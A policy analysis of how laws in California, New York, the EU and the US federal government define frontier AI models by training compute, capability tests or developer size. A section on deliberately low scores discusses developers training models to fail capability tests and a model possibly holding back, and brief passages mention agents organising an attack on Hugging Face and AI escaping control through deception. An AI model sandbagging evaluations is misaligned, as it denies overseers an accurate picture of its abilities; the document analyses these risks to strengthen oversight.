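New York originally defined a large developer by its spending on compute, with a threshold of \$100 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced this with California's revenue test. The change matters for well-funded startups with little revenue. Heim and Koessler estimate that compute for a run of $10^{26}$ operations costs about \$70 million, assuming an optimistic rental price and excluding staff and experiments. A startup that paid for two such runs would have been a large developer under the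 original Act, but under the amended one it needs no safety framework until it meets the revenue test.

### Counting fine-tuning

All three definitions add up the compute for the original training run and for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A model that takes $9.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations to pre-train and 10% more to refine therefore uses about $1.05 \times 10^{26}$, just over the $10^{26}$ threshold. The EU's AI Act also counts the compute for generating synthetic training data. By contrast, California's earlier bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a separate covered model only if the fine-tuning itself took more than $3 \times 10^{25}$ operations, as Pistillo and colleagues explain in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*.

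Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. The scaling laws that connect compute to performance describe pre-training. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the highest figure they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was about 14%. Companies also fine-tune the same model many times, so they would have to keep recalculating the total if fine-tuning counted.

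This advice holds only while post-training uses little compute. If the developer of the mixture-of-experts model above spent as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, the total would double to $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ and exceed the EU's threshold, but Heim and Koessler's method would still put the model below it. They also report that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so even counting all the compute can badly understate the effect of post-training.

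Training compute is harder to apply as a definition when a company fine-tunes somebody else's model. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, uses the example of Airbnb, which relies heavily on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. If the compute for the original model counts, Airbnb might be classed as a large frontier developer for fine-tuning a customer-service assistant, and it couldn't easily check whether it was over the threshold because Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much compute it used. If the original compute doesn't count, companies such as Cursor, which makes programming tools, could build near-frontier products on open models with little oversight. Curl suggests counting all the compute but limiting the duties to companies with a substantial AI development business.

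SB 53 may already exclude Airbnb, because it defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and Airbnb itself would have used only a little of the total. But the same subsection refers back to the cumulative definition, so a court could read it either way. The engrossed Illinois bill leaves out the quoted words, which weakens the argument that Airbnb is excluded there.

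The statute lets California's Department of Technology only recommend changes to the definition, though Curl writes that the department can update it. The department must send its recommendations to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation. Public comments on the review closed on 1 June 2026, according to the department's page *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The department has to aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify, which favours compute over almost any test of ability.

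### Why use such a crude measure?

The best practical argument for defining frontier models by compute is probably that a rule can apply before a model exists. Companies plan expensive training runs carefully, so they know in advance roughly how much compute they will need. A rule based on compute can therefore require, for example, good security during training so that nobody steals the model. A test of the finished model's capabilities would come too late to trigger that requirement.

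Outsiders can also check compute without learning much about the model. A cloud provider can tell how many chips a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's data or software. And compute is hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model. A developer trying to stay below a capability threshold, however, could adjust its model to score worse on the relevant benchmark without losing much ability.

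Because large runs are expensive, a high threshold leaves out universities and most small companies. The amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has doubled about every 2.1 years, so this advantage shrinks over time. At that rate, the \$70 million run would cost about \$26 million three years later. The revenue threshold in the state laws protects small companies from the heavier duties even as costs fall.

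Pistillo and colleagues also argue that models trained at a greater scale may have new abilities that evaluators fail to detect. A compute threshold can subject such a model to scrutiny before anyone knows which ability to look for, whereas under a capability threshold, someone has to name the ability first. Before the attack on Hugging Face, no test would have flagged the agents' ability to organise themselves. A compute threshold would still have covered the models involved if they were trained with enough compute.

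The weak point of a compute-based definition is its connection to risk. Training compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is imperfect. If each had a strength of 0.9, and each quantity depended linearly on the one before it with no other connection between them, the correlation between compute and risk would be $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. With strengths of 0.7, it would be about 0.34. Risk also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well prepared everyone else is.

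Heim and Koessler accept this and call compute a very crude proxy. They therefore want to use a compute threshold only as a first filter, which triggers notification and closer examination. Capability tests would then determine most of the safeguards. Regulators in other fields also use crude first filters. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess their risks, even though a popular platform isn't necessarily dangerous.

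They argue that the cruder the measure is, the less expensive and less final the duties attached to it should be. Banning a harmless model would do far more damage than requiring an unnecessary report on it, which would waste some money. The state laws fit this principle fairly well, since they mostly require disclosure. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also favors mandatory transparency as a starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

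### Efficiency gains

In 2024 Sara Hooker questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds based on it could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that her paper lacked nuance about the purpose of thresholds and misrepresented the laws that use them. Their reply answers part of the objection, because a threshold used as a first filter can be crude. But while the next stage can clear a harmless model that the filter catches, a dangerous model that it misses may get no further review.

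Better training methods make the second error more common, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same performance. Estimates of the rate differ a lot. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* uses an estimate that efficiency doubles every 16 months, while Pistillo and colleagues cite research that found it doubled every 9 months for both image classifiers and language models. Another common assumption is that efficiency triples each year.

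| Assumed gain in efficiency | Gain per year | Compute needed three years later for what once took $10^{26}$ FLOP | Time until $10^{25}$ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 16 months | 1.7-fold | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 4.4 years |
| Doubling every 9 months | 2.5-fold | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 2.5 years |
| Tripling every year | 3-fold | $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ | 2.1 years |

At any of these rates, a developer can soon match one of today's models trained with $10^{26}$ operations while using far less compute than the states' threshold. At the two faster rates, the compute needed will also fall below the EU's threshold within three years. These rates describe general performance, so the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill may fall faster or more slowly.

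Heim and Koessler describe such gains as natural progress, not circumvention. The distinction matters for judging a developer's honesty, but the model falls outside the rule either way. California's legislators anticipated this in SB 53, which includes a finding that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risks and that the state may then need another law.

#### Which way to move the line

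Regulators could respond by lowering the threshold as efficiency improves, but they may also have reasons to raise it. They may learn that models just above it are harmless, and as compute gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more developers with fewer resources. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a comment on California's policy plans, supports regular updates and says numerical thresholds are especially likely to become outdated.

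Whether a legislature should raise or lower the threshold over time depends on which models it wants to cover. If efficiency triples every year, it has to divide the threshold by three each year to keep covering a fixed level of ability. If the largest runs grow fourfold a year, it has to multiply the threshold by four each year to cover only the leading models. Starting from $10^{26}$, the first rule gives $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ after three years and the second gives $6.4 \times 10^{27}$, about 1,700 times as much. A threshold that stays at $10^{26}$ covers a growing number of models that are no longer leading and misses a growing number that are as capable as those it originally covered.

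Regulators could also adjust the measurement instead of the threshold. "Effective compute" multiplies the actual number of operations by the gain in efficiency since a base year. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk but much harder to measure. As the table shows, the result depends on the assumed rate of efficiency gain. After three years, a run of $10^{25}$ operations counts as $4.8 \times 10^{25}$ at the slowest rate, which is below the states' threshold, and as $1.6 \times 10^{26}$ or $2.7 \times 10^{26}$ at the other two, which is above it. A developer covered by such a rule would have good reason to challenge the estimate in court.

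### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Curl points out that the student can rival the teacher with far less training compute. Training a 70-billion-parameter student on 15 trillion tokens takes about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, even if training the teacher took $3 \times 10^{26}$.

Counting the compute used to generate the teacher's answers would still leave the student below both thresholds. Generating text takes about two operations per active parameter per token, so a teacher with 500 billion active parameters could write 2 trillion tokens with about $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The student could exceed a threshold only if the law also counted the teacher's own training compute, which the student's developer may not know.

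New York's original RAISE Act explicitly covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than \$5 million, according to a law-firm article on JD Supra. The amended Act's definitions no longer mention distillation.

Curl is only partly right to warn that a developer could avoid SB 53 by training a large teacher and distilling it into a smaller model. Training the teacher already makes the company a frontier developer. If its revenue is high enough, it needs a safety framework for the teacher and has to report its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But if it releases only the student, it doesn't have to publish a transparency report, and SB 53 encourages but doesn't require it to report incidents involving the student. SB 53 doesn't cover a company that distils another company's model and never trains a large one itself.

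How much this matters depends on how closely the student model resembles its teacher. A student that matches its teacher's benchmark scores may still lack abilities that the benchmarks don't measure. An evaluator would have to test the student separately to find out, and nobody has a reason to do that under a compute threshold.

### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 are the clearest example of two models whose ranking by training compute doesn't match their ranking by capability. GPT-5 is more capable but probably used less compute, so any threshold between the two totals would have covered the weaker model and missed the stronger one.

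OpenAI hasn't published either total, so the comparison is probably right but not certain. A change in training method probably explains the difference. GPT-5 can reason at length before it answers, which GPT-4.5 wasn't designed to do, and developers teach this skill mainly through reinforcement learning. The state laws count that training, but an operation used for reinforcement learning may add more ability than one used for pre-training.

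Compute generally correlates with ability, even if one pair of models doesn't fit the pattern. Some developers get more out of the same compute than others, which Ruan and colleagues' scaling laws allow for. A difference in method can easily outweigh a twofold difference in compute, but is much less likely to outweigh a thousandfold one. A compute threshold therefore works well for separating a leading model from a student's project, but poorly for ranking the leading models. That weakness is acceptable if the threshold is far below the frontier and the duties it triggers are light, since all the leading models will be above it.

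The compute a model uses after training causes a different problem. A model with 49 billion active parameters uses about $10^{19}$ operations to generate 100 million tokens, or roughly a millionth of the training compute in the mixture-of-experts example. Yet budgets of that size can greatly change results, as they did in UK AISI's tests. Adding the compute for a single difficult task to the training total would therefore change almost no model's legal status, however much that compute changed what the model could do.

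Pistillo and colleagues note that the compute used by all of a model's users together can exceed the training compute by several orders of magnitude, but that total mostly measures popularity. Heim and Koessler suggest the number of users as a possible second criterion because it affects how much harm a faulty model could do. However, a regulator can't know that number before release.

### How many models will cross the lines

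Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold. They started from the total compute available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that developers would use 40% of it to train models for release, falling to 30% in 2027. They divided this training compute between large and small models in the same way as in 2017–2023. They ran the calculation 1,000 times, varying assumptions such as the share of each year's training compute that goes to the largest run.

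The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first two forecast columns are running totals, and the last counts only models released that year.

| Year | Total above $10^{25}$ FLOP by the end of the year | Total above $10^{26}$ FLOP by the end of the year | New models within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
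| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

A threshold set relative to the largest training run gives a much steadier count, because it rises as fast as the models' training compute. Comparing the columns directly exaggerates this advantage, since running totals can only go up. Subtracting each median from the next gives the number of new models above the fixed threshold of $10^{26}$ each year, which still rises from about 7 in 2025 to about 34 in 2028. That is about a fivefold increase, compared with a twelvefold increase in the running total.

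Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and all the true counts fell within its 90% intervals. They call this considerable evidence for the forecasts, but it is weaker than that because they built the method using data from the same years and some of the intervals were very wide. For 2021, the interval for the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest training run was 5 to 34. The median estimate was 9, and the true number was 19.

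The forecasts also don't show how many models each law will cover. Kumar and Manning point out that some models will be available only in countries such as China, and that the EU's rules may not apply to image and video generators. But companies that modify existing models could add to the number. Under the state laws, the burden grows more slowly than the number of models, because a large company with ten frontier models needs ten transparency reports but only one safety framework.

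Kumar and Manning say that whether a relative threshold is better depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being ahead of everyone else. A model that can write working exploits doesn't become safer when a competitor trains a larger one, but it may drop below a relative threshold. For example, if the threshold is a tenth of the largest training run and that run took $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations, the threshold would be $5 \times 10^{25}$. A single new run of $5 \times 10^{27}$ would raise it to $5 \times 10^{26}$, and a model trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$ would no longer be covered.

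A relative threshold also requires knowing the size of the largest training run, which developers often keep secret. A regulator could require developers to report their runs confidentially and publish only the resulting threshold. Kumar and Manning describe a version where the regulator sets the threshold at the start of each three-month period. Developers would then know which threshold applies when they begin training, but a run that lasts longer than three months could end under a different one, so the law would have to specify which applies.

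## Defining frontier models by capability

A capability-based definition covers a model because of what it can do, regardless of how much compute its developer used. It would include a distilled model that matches its teacher and exclude an expensive model that performs poorly. But someone has to choose the tests, set the pass mark, and decide who runs the tests and when. The EU and the US federal government both use such definitions, but neither the EU's AI Act nor the American order of June 2026 names a test that a developer could run to find out whether the definition covers its model.

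### The EU's procedure

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, a model enters this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", as measured by suitable technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

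Under the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities. Compute is only evidence of capability. *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes it as one of the relevant approximations at the time the law took effect. A model trained with less compute can still be in the Act's systemic-risk category, and the developer of a model trained with more can argue that it doesn't belong there.

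According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the condition, or once the developer learns that it will. A company planning a training run of $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations knows before training starts that its model will meet the condition, so the procedure can begin before there is a model to test.

The developer can attach arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that these arguments must be based on the model's capabilities. If the Commission rejects them, the model stays in the category. A rebuttal is difficult because the developer submits the arguments with the notification, when the model may be half trained. The developer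 can forecast the model's benchmark scores from smaller models, but can't yet show that the finished model will lack a dangerous ability.

The Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, counts seven criteria, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. The recital also mentions a model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission makes an overall assessment without a formula, so it could designate a distilled model trained with $6 \times 10^{24}$ operations if it found the model as capable as the leading models.

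It could also designate a mediocre model that very many people use. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes a study for the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service. The study proposes ways to measure how many users a model has for this purpose. Counting users makes sense if the concern is an error that affects millions of people at once, but it doesn't measure capability.

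After designation, a developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give reasons that have arisen since the decision. The frontier rises 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, or about seven points in six months. A model designated for matching the leaders could by then be well behind them and still be just as able to do harm.

The European Commission can amend the compute threshold and add benchmarks through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts under powers the Act gives it. In its questions and answers on the Act, the Commission says it may change the threshold or add others so that the rule keeps singling out the most advanced models. The threshold was still $10^{25}$ in the text in force on 27 July 2026, after that summer's amendments to the Act.

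This leaves a gap for strong models trained with little compute. Their developers must notify the Commission if the models have high-impact capabilities, but they can't tell from a threshold of "the most advanced models" which tests to run or how close to the leader a model must be to qualify.

### Turning "most advanced" into a score

Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, suggested a way to fill this gap. The JRC published their study, but it doesn't represent the Commission's position. They adapted Ruan and colleagues' method, which summarises many benchmark scores in a few numbers, and kept only the first number, a measure of general ability.

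They ran 33 models on four benchmarks and put the scores on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. It accounted for 69% of the variation. The resulting formula is

$$\text{score} = 2.60M + 3.27G + 2.30A + 1.98H - 5.25$$

where $M$, $G$, $A$ and $H$ are the fractions of correct answers on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of the MMLU exam), GPQA Diamond (science), the hardest level of MATH, and HumanEval (programming). The regulator picks a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high has high-impact capabilities. Hobbhahn and colleagues used GPT-4o as an example.

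| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA Diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 79% | 66% | 95% | 97% | 3.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 55% | 66% | 88% | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 74% | 44% | 48% | 90% | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 70% | 42% | 56% | 87% | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73% | 36% | 45% | 83% | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50% | 7% | 27% | 23% | −2.66 |

Two of these models would be classified differently if the EU used this score instead of compute. Llama 3.1 405B took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train, well above the EU's threshold, but it scores below GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters, trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below the threshold, but the model scores clearly above GPT-4o.

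#### Where the line falls

The choice of reference model matters more than the formula. Nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o, but only two match or exceed o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave this choice to the regulator and suggest that o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would have been more realistic choices by July 2025.

They also tested the ranking's stability by removing one benchmark at a time, which changed the order of only 3–5% of model pairs. The ranking as a whole is therefore fairly stable, but a legal dispute would be about models close to the line. Mistral Large would have ranked above GPT-4o if it had answered four more of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions correctly. A regulator could set a band around the line and test models within it further before classifying them.

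DeepSeek-R1 has a more serious problem. This reasoning model scored lower than some much weaker models because it kept running out of tokens before it answered. Hobbhahn and colleagues point out the fault and present the whole table as an illustration. But they also propose a cheaper staged procedure, with example pass marks, in which a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro needs no further tests. DeepSeek-R1 would have failed at that stage, and nobody would have had a reason to look at it again.

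#### Deliberately low scores

A developer could arrange the same result on purpose, by running the model badly or training it to fail. The stages make this easier because one low score is enough. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions and specify exactly how to run each test. If the regulator gets a substantially better result with the developer's stated methods, the regulator's result counts. They also expect reputation to discourage cheating, since customers see a low score as a sign of a poor model.

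Reputation is a good safeguard against deliberately low scores on tests of general ability, because developers compete for high ones. Developers have the opposite incentive on tests of dangerous skills, since a developer loses no customers when its model scores badly at designing viruses. For those tests the regulator needs its own access to the model, including the right to fine-tune it on correct answers. It could do this for a random sample of the models that failed, so that developers can't count on a low score to avoid further testing.

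#### Updating the tests

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend revising the benchmarks and the threshold every six months. Their own list shows the need for this, since it includes HumanEval, which they already suspected in 2025 was saturated, and a 50-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI and Epoch AI have since found to be flawed. They would drop a benchmark once the top three models are within one percentage point of its natural ceiling. The many faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified may permanently keep every model below such a ceiling, so the regulator also needs the power to lower the ceiling, as they suggest.

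When the regulator replaces a benchmark, it can run the reference model on the new one to keep the threshold at the same level of ability. This requires a working copy of the reference model, so the regulator should secure one before the developer retires the model.

Revisions of this kind would not turn a general score into a test of specific dangers. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that adding programming benchmarks would not help assess biological capabilities.

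### The NSA's classified benchmark

The US federal government has focused on one danger, models' advanced cyber capabilities. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of these capabilities and to determine when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

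The order also set up a voluntary programme. Developers can ask whether a model under development would qualify, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help to choose those partners. The order states that it doesn't authorise a mandatory licence for releasing models.

The White House announced on 3 August that its AI framework was complete. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself isn't classified, but the White House hasn't published it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

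#### Reasons for secrecy

There are good reasons to keep a cyber benchmark secret. Published tasks can end up in training data, and a developer that knows the pass mark can aim just below it. The tasks may also reveal which flaws the NSA knows about. A columnist at Semafor sees the programme mainly as a way to give the government a head start, useful for both attack and defence, that it would want to keep private anyway. He adds that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the government has less to hide than people assume.

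These reasons apply to the questions and the results more than to the rules. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, compares the programme with export controls. For those controls, the government has long published thresholds, such as encryption key length, so that companies can work out their obligations, while keeping its assessment methods classified. She wants the government to publish the kinds of capability that lead to designation, the standard of evidence and the procedure.

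The comparison is limited because an exporter can look up a key's length, but a developer has to test a model to learn what it can do. A published description such as "can break into a defended network without human help" would still leave some uncertainty. The NSA could reduce that uncertainty by releasing a practice set of older tasks, along with the score that would have led to designation.

#### Can a developer refuse or appeal?

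Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objects that the designation isn't voluntary, even though handing over the model is. In a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026), he wrote that the NSA decides using a benchmark "you can't see or contest". The order lets the agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not learn why its model qualified.

De Mooy doubts that companies can easily decline to take part, even though the designation formally has few consequences for those that do. In the two months before the framework was due, the government used an export-control order to shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group for two weeks. She thinks companies probably cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them. She proposes a written explanation for each decision, an appeal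 to another authority, and automatic permission to release the model when the review period ends.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu criticises the NSA director's role in both setting the standard and deciding whether a model meets it, which leaves nobody outside able to catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory act as assessors, with cleared agencies keeping the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. But they depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of developers than of the government.

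#### What the benchmark may miss

A model that could help somebody make a biological virus but is poor at hacking wouldn't be a covered frontier model under the order. Even within computer security, the public can't tell how much the benchmark covers. On 2 December 2026 the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but didn't name the affected systems.

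Finding a mathematical weakness in a cipher and exploiting a bug in a browser are different skills, and a model could be much better at one than the other. The NSA may well test both. If it doesn't, the disclosures were more useful than the benchmark in this case, which is a good argument for requiring developers to report abilities they didn't expect.

It also isn't clear which models the NSA gets to test. Semafor, citing Politico, reported that the vetting would focus on American developers' top products and leave out cheaper ones. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that later that month the agency's deputy director wanted access to all models but didn't say which companies were taking part. Wider access would help with small models that are unexpectedly good at hacking, since nobody would have to guess in advance which ones to test.

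The terminology may change again. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that another order, signed on 29 September, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order also calls for a proposed legal definition of the new term by late November. For now the two terms mean the same thing, and only Congress can change the definition in federal law.

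### Thresholds that companies set

Developers have their own capability thresholds for adding safeguards, such as OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity and its "High" level for biological and chemical weapons. These thresholds describe specific dangers, so a model can cross one even if competitors' models are much better.

A company can apply a capability threshold earlier than a regulator can, because it has the unfinished model and can test it without safeguards. It can also act on weaker evidence, as developers did when they couldn't rule out that their models would help with weapons. Lawmakers who want to copy these thresholds have to decide whether a law should apply to a model only after tests show it has a capability, or by default until tests make that capability unlikely.

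The choice can determine whether a rule covers a model. In the earlier example, the model that failed a test still had about a 2% chance of having the dangerous ability if we assume it tried, and about an 8% chance if we assume it might have held back. A rule that covers any model with more than a 5% chance would exclude it under the first assumption and include it under the second. A rule that requires proof of the ability would exclude it under both.

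The weakness is that a company writes its own thresholds, judges whether its model has crossed them, and can revise them. Liu's objection to the NSA applies here too, and the company also has a commercial interest in the result. The state laws require large developers to publish and follow a framework, so thresholds are harder to ignore, but each company still chooses where to set them. Regulators could set a common minimum for a few dangers and let companies add others.

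### Choices in drafting a definition

#### General ability or specific dangers

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, defined the models it covered partly by specific dangers. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes its main definition, which covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters that were very good at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. Examples of these tasks were making it much easier for non-experts to produce weapons of mass destruction, powerful automated hacking, and escaping human control through deception. The definition also included models that could easily be modified to do these things, and it applied even to models with safeguards.

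This definition comes close to what regulators are worried about, but "high levels of performance" is hard to apply without a test. The order therefore set temporary compute thresholds for its reporting duties, of $10^{26}$ operations in general and $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

General ability is easier to measure because many benchmarks already exist. It is also a reasonable warning sign for abilities nobody has tested, since skills tend to improve together. For example, Mythos Preview's hacking skills came with better coding. Defining frontier models by general ability is therefore a good basis for duties such as searching for unexpected abilities, but a danger test is better for restricting access.

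#### Fixed or relative

An early version of California's SB 1047 included a fixed threshold for general capability. Besides models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, it covered any model trained with enough compute that it could be expected to perform as well as a model above $10^{26}$ would have in 2024. This second test was meant to keep efficient models covered as training methods improved. But few if any models had used that much compute in 2024, so developers would have had to guess how well such a model would have performed. A named model or a list of scores would have been easier to apply.

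The legislators later dropped this clause and required that training also cost more than \$100 million. The first version would have also covered strong models trained with little compute, while the final version excluded models trained cheaply with a lot of compute, largely because the legislators replaced "or" with "and".

A relative threshold, such as the EU's "most advanced" models, keeps the number of covered models manageable. If a law covered every model within ten points of the leader on Epoch AI's index, and the frontier rose 14 points a year, a model that started level with the leader would drop out after about eight and a half months. That time limit would suit a duty to search a new model for unknown abilities, because people will have learned a lot about the model by then, but falling behind the leader would be a poor reason to lift protections against misuse.

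#### Who tests, and when

Developers know their models best, but regulators and outside assessors have less reason to want a particular result. Developers could run the standard tests on every model, and outsiders could repeat some of them and choose a few of their own.

A law can define frontier models by capability even though nobody knows a model's final scores until after training, which is the usual objection to such definitions. If a developer expects a new model to beat one that the law already covers, the law can cover the new model provisionally from the start of training. The developer tests saved copies during training, and the regulator lifts the provisional status if the finished model turns out weaker. OpenAI's monitoring rule, which compares new models with GPT-5.6 Sol, already works in a similar way.

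Early coverage matters because models can do damage before release. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an internal research model, so a review in the 30 days before release would have come too late. Tests also need repeating after major fine-tuning or when the model gets new tools, since either can change its capabilities.

### Five rules and four models

The effect of these choices is easier to see with examples. The four models below are invented, and so are their figures:

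| | Leader | Large weak model | Small distilled model | Biology model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | $3 \times 10^{27}$ | $2 \times 10^{26}$ | $6 \times 10^{24}$ | $5 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Score on a general index | 170 | 145 | 163 | None, since it doesn't process ordinary text |
| Dangerous skills | Hacking and biology | None | Hacking | Biology |
| Developer's yearly spending on AI | \$20 billion | \$2 billion | \$80 million | \$20 million |

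Here is which models each rule would cover:

| Rule | Leader | Large weak model | Small distilled model | Biology model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than $10^{26}$ FLOP | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| At least a tenth of the largest training run | Yes | No | No | No |
| Within ten index points of the leader | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Passes a test of dangerous hacking or biology skills | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
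| Developer spends over \$1 billion a year on AI | Yes | Yes | No | No |

All five rules cover the leader, so lawmakers who considered only today's best-known models would find it hard to tell the rules apart. The two compute rules give different results for the large weak model because the relative threshold has risen to $3 \times 10^{26}$.

The index rule handles the two general-purpose models near the middle of the table well, but it has no score for the biology model. It would also drop the distilled model as soon as a new leader scored more than 173, even though the distilled model's hacking skills would not have changed.

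The danger test gives the best answers, but only because the example already lists what each model can do. In reality, someone has to think of testing the biology model. Its developer spends just \$20 million a year, and the model would attract little attention on general leaderboards. A cyber-only test like the NSA's would miss it. Biden's lower threshold for models trained on biological sequences would have covered it, since its training compute of $5 \times 10^{23}$ operations is above the threshold of $10^{23}$. A regulator can therefore use a low compute threshold for one kind of data to find models to test.

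The danger test would also miss a fifth model whose only dangerous skill is one nobody has thought of. The compute and spending rules would cover that model if it were large or came from a rich company. Its developer would then have to do whatever searching, reporting or security work the law requires, but the rules themselves wouldn't reveal the skill.

### Combining the rules

Testing every model for every danger would cost too much, so most proposals use a rule that is cheap to apply to decide which models to test. Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year and ten have a dangerous skill. A test for that skill detects 90% of the models that have it and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If a regulator tests all 1,000 models, it finds nine of the ten on average and wrongly flags about 50.

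Now suppose a compute filter selects 48 models, including eight of the dangerous ones. The regulator runs 48 tests instead of 1,000, wrongly flags about two models, and finds about seven of the ten dangerous ones. Most of the loss comes from the two models that never got tested. If $f$ is the share of dangerous models that the filter selects, $g$ the share of the remainder that arrives by some other route, and $d$ the test's detection rate, the share found is

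$$\big(f + (1-f)g\big)\,d$$

If the filter is the only route to testing, the share of dangerous models found is $0.8 \times 0.9$, or 72%. If high index scores, incident reports and tips from users bring in half of the dangerous models that the filter missed, the share rises to 81%, though this requires a few more tests. A better test can't make up for the lack of a second route, because even a perfect test would find only 80% of the dangerous models.

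The EU's procedure has the main parts of such a system. It uses compute as a filter, lets providers argue that a model caught by the filter doesn't belong, and lets the Commission designate other models. It still lacks settled tests for deciding rebuttals and designations consistently.

De Mooy proposes a similar combination for the US, with a public compute or capability screen followed by tests for dangerous abilities. She would also consider major changes after training, the number of users, incidents, and whether anyone can download the model. Downloadability matters because a developer that finds a dangerous skill after releasing the weights can't take them back. Open-weight models should therefore be tested for dangerous abilities before release, even if they are somewhat behind the leading model.

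#### Rules aimed at companies

A law can also attach duties to the developer instead of the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in 2025, and Anthropic's 2026 draft bill also applies its rules to companies. The state laws already do this in part, since their heavier duties depend on revenue.

Some duties fit a company better than a model. Protecting trade secrets and model weights, letting employees report problems, and monitoring internal experiments all involve the whole organisation. A company-based rule also covers what models do together. De Mooy points out that important capabilities increasingly come from systems of interacting models, as in the attack on Hugging Face, and that a review of one model at a time can overlook them.

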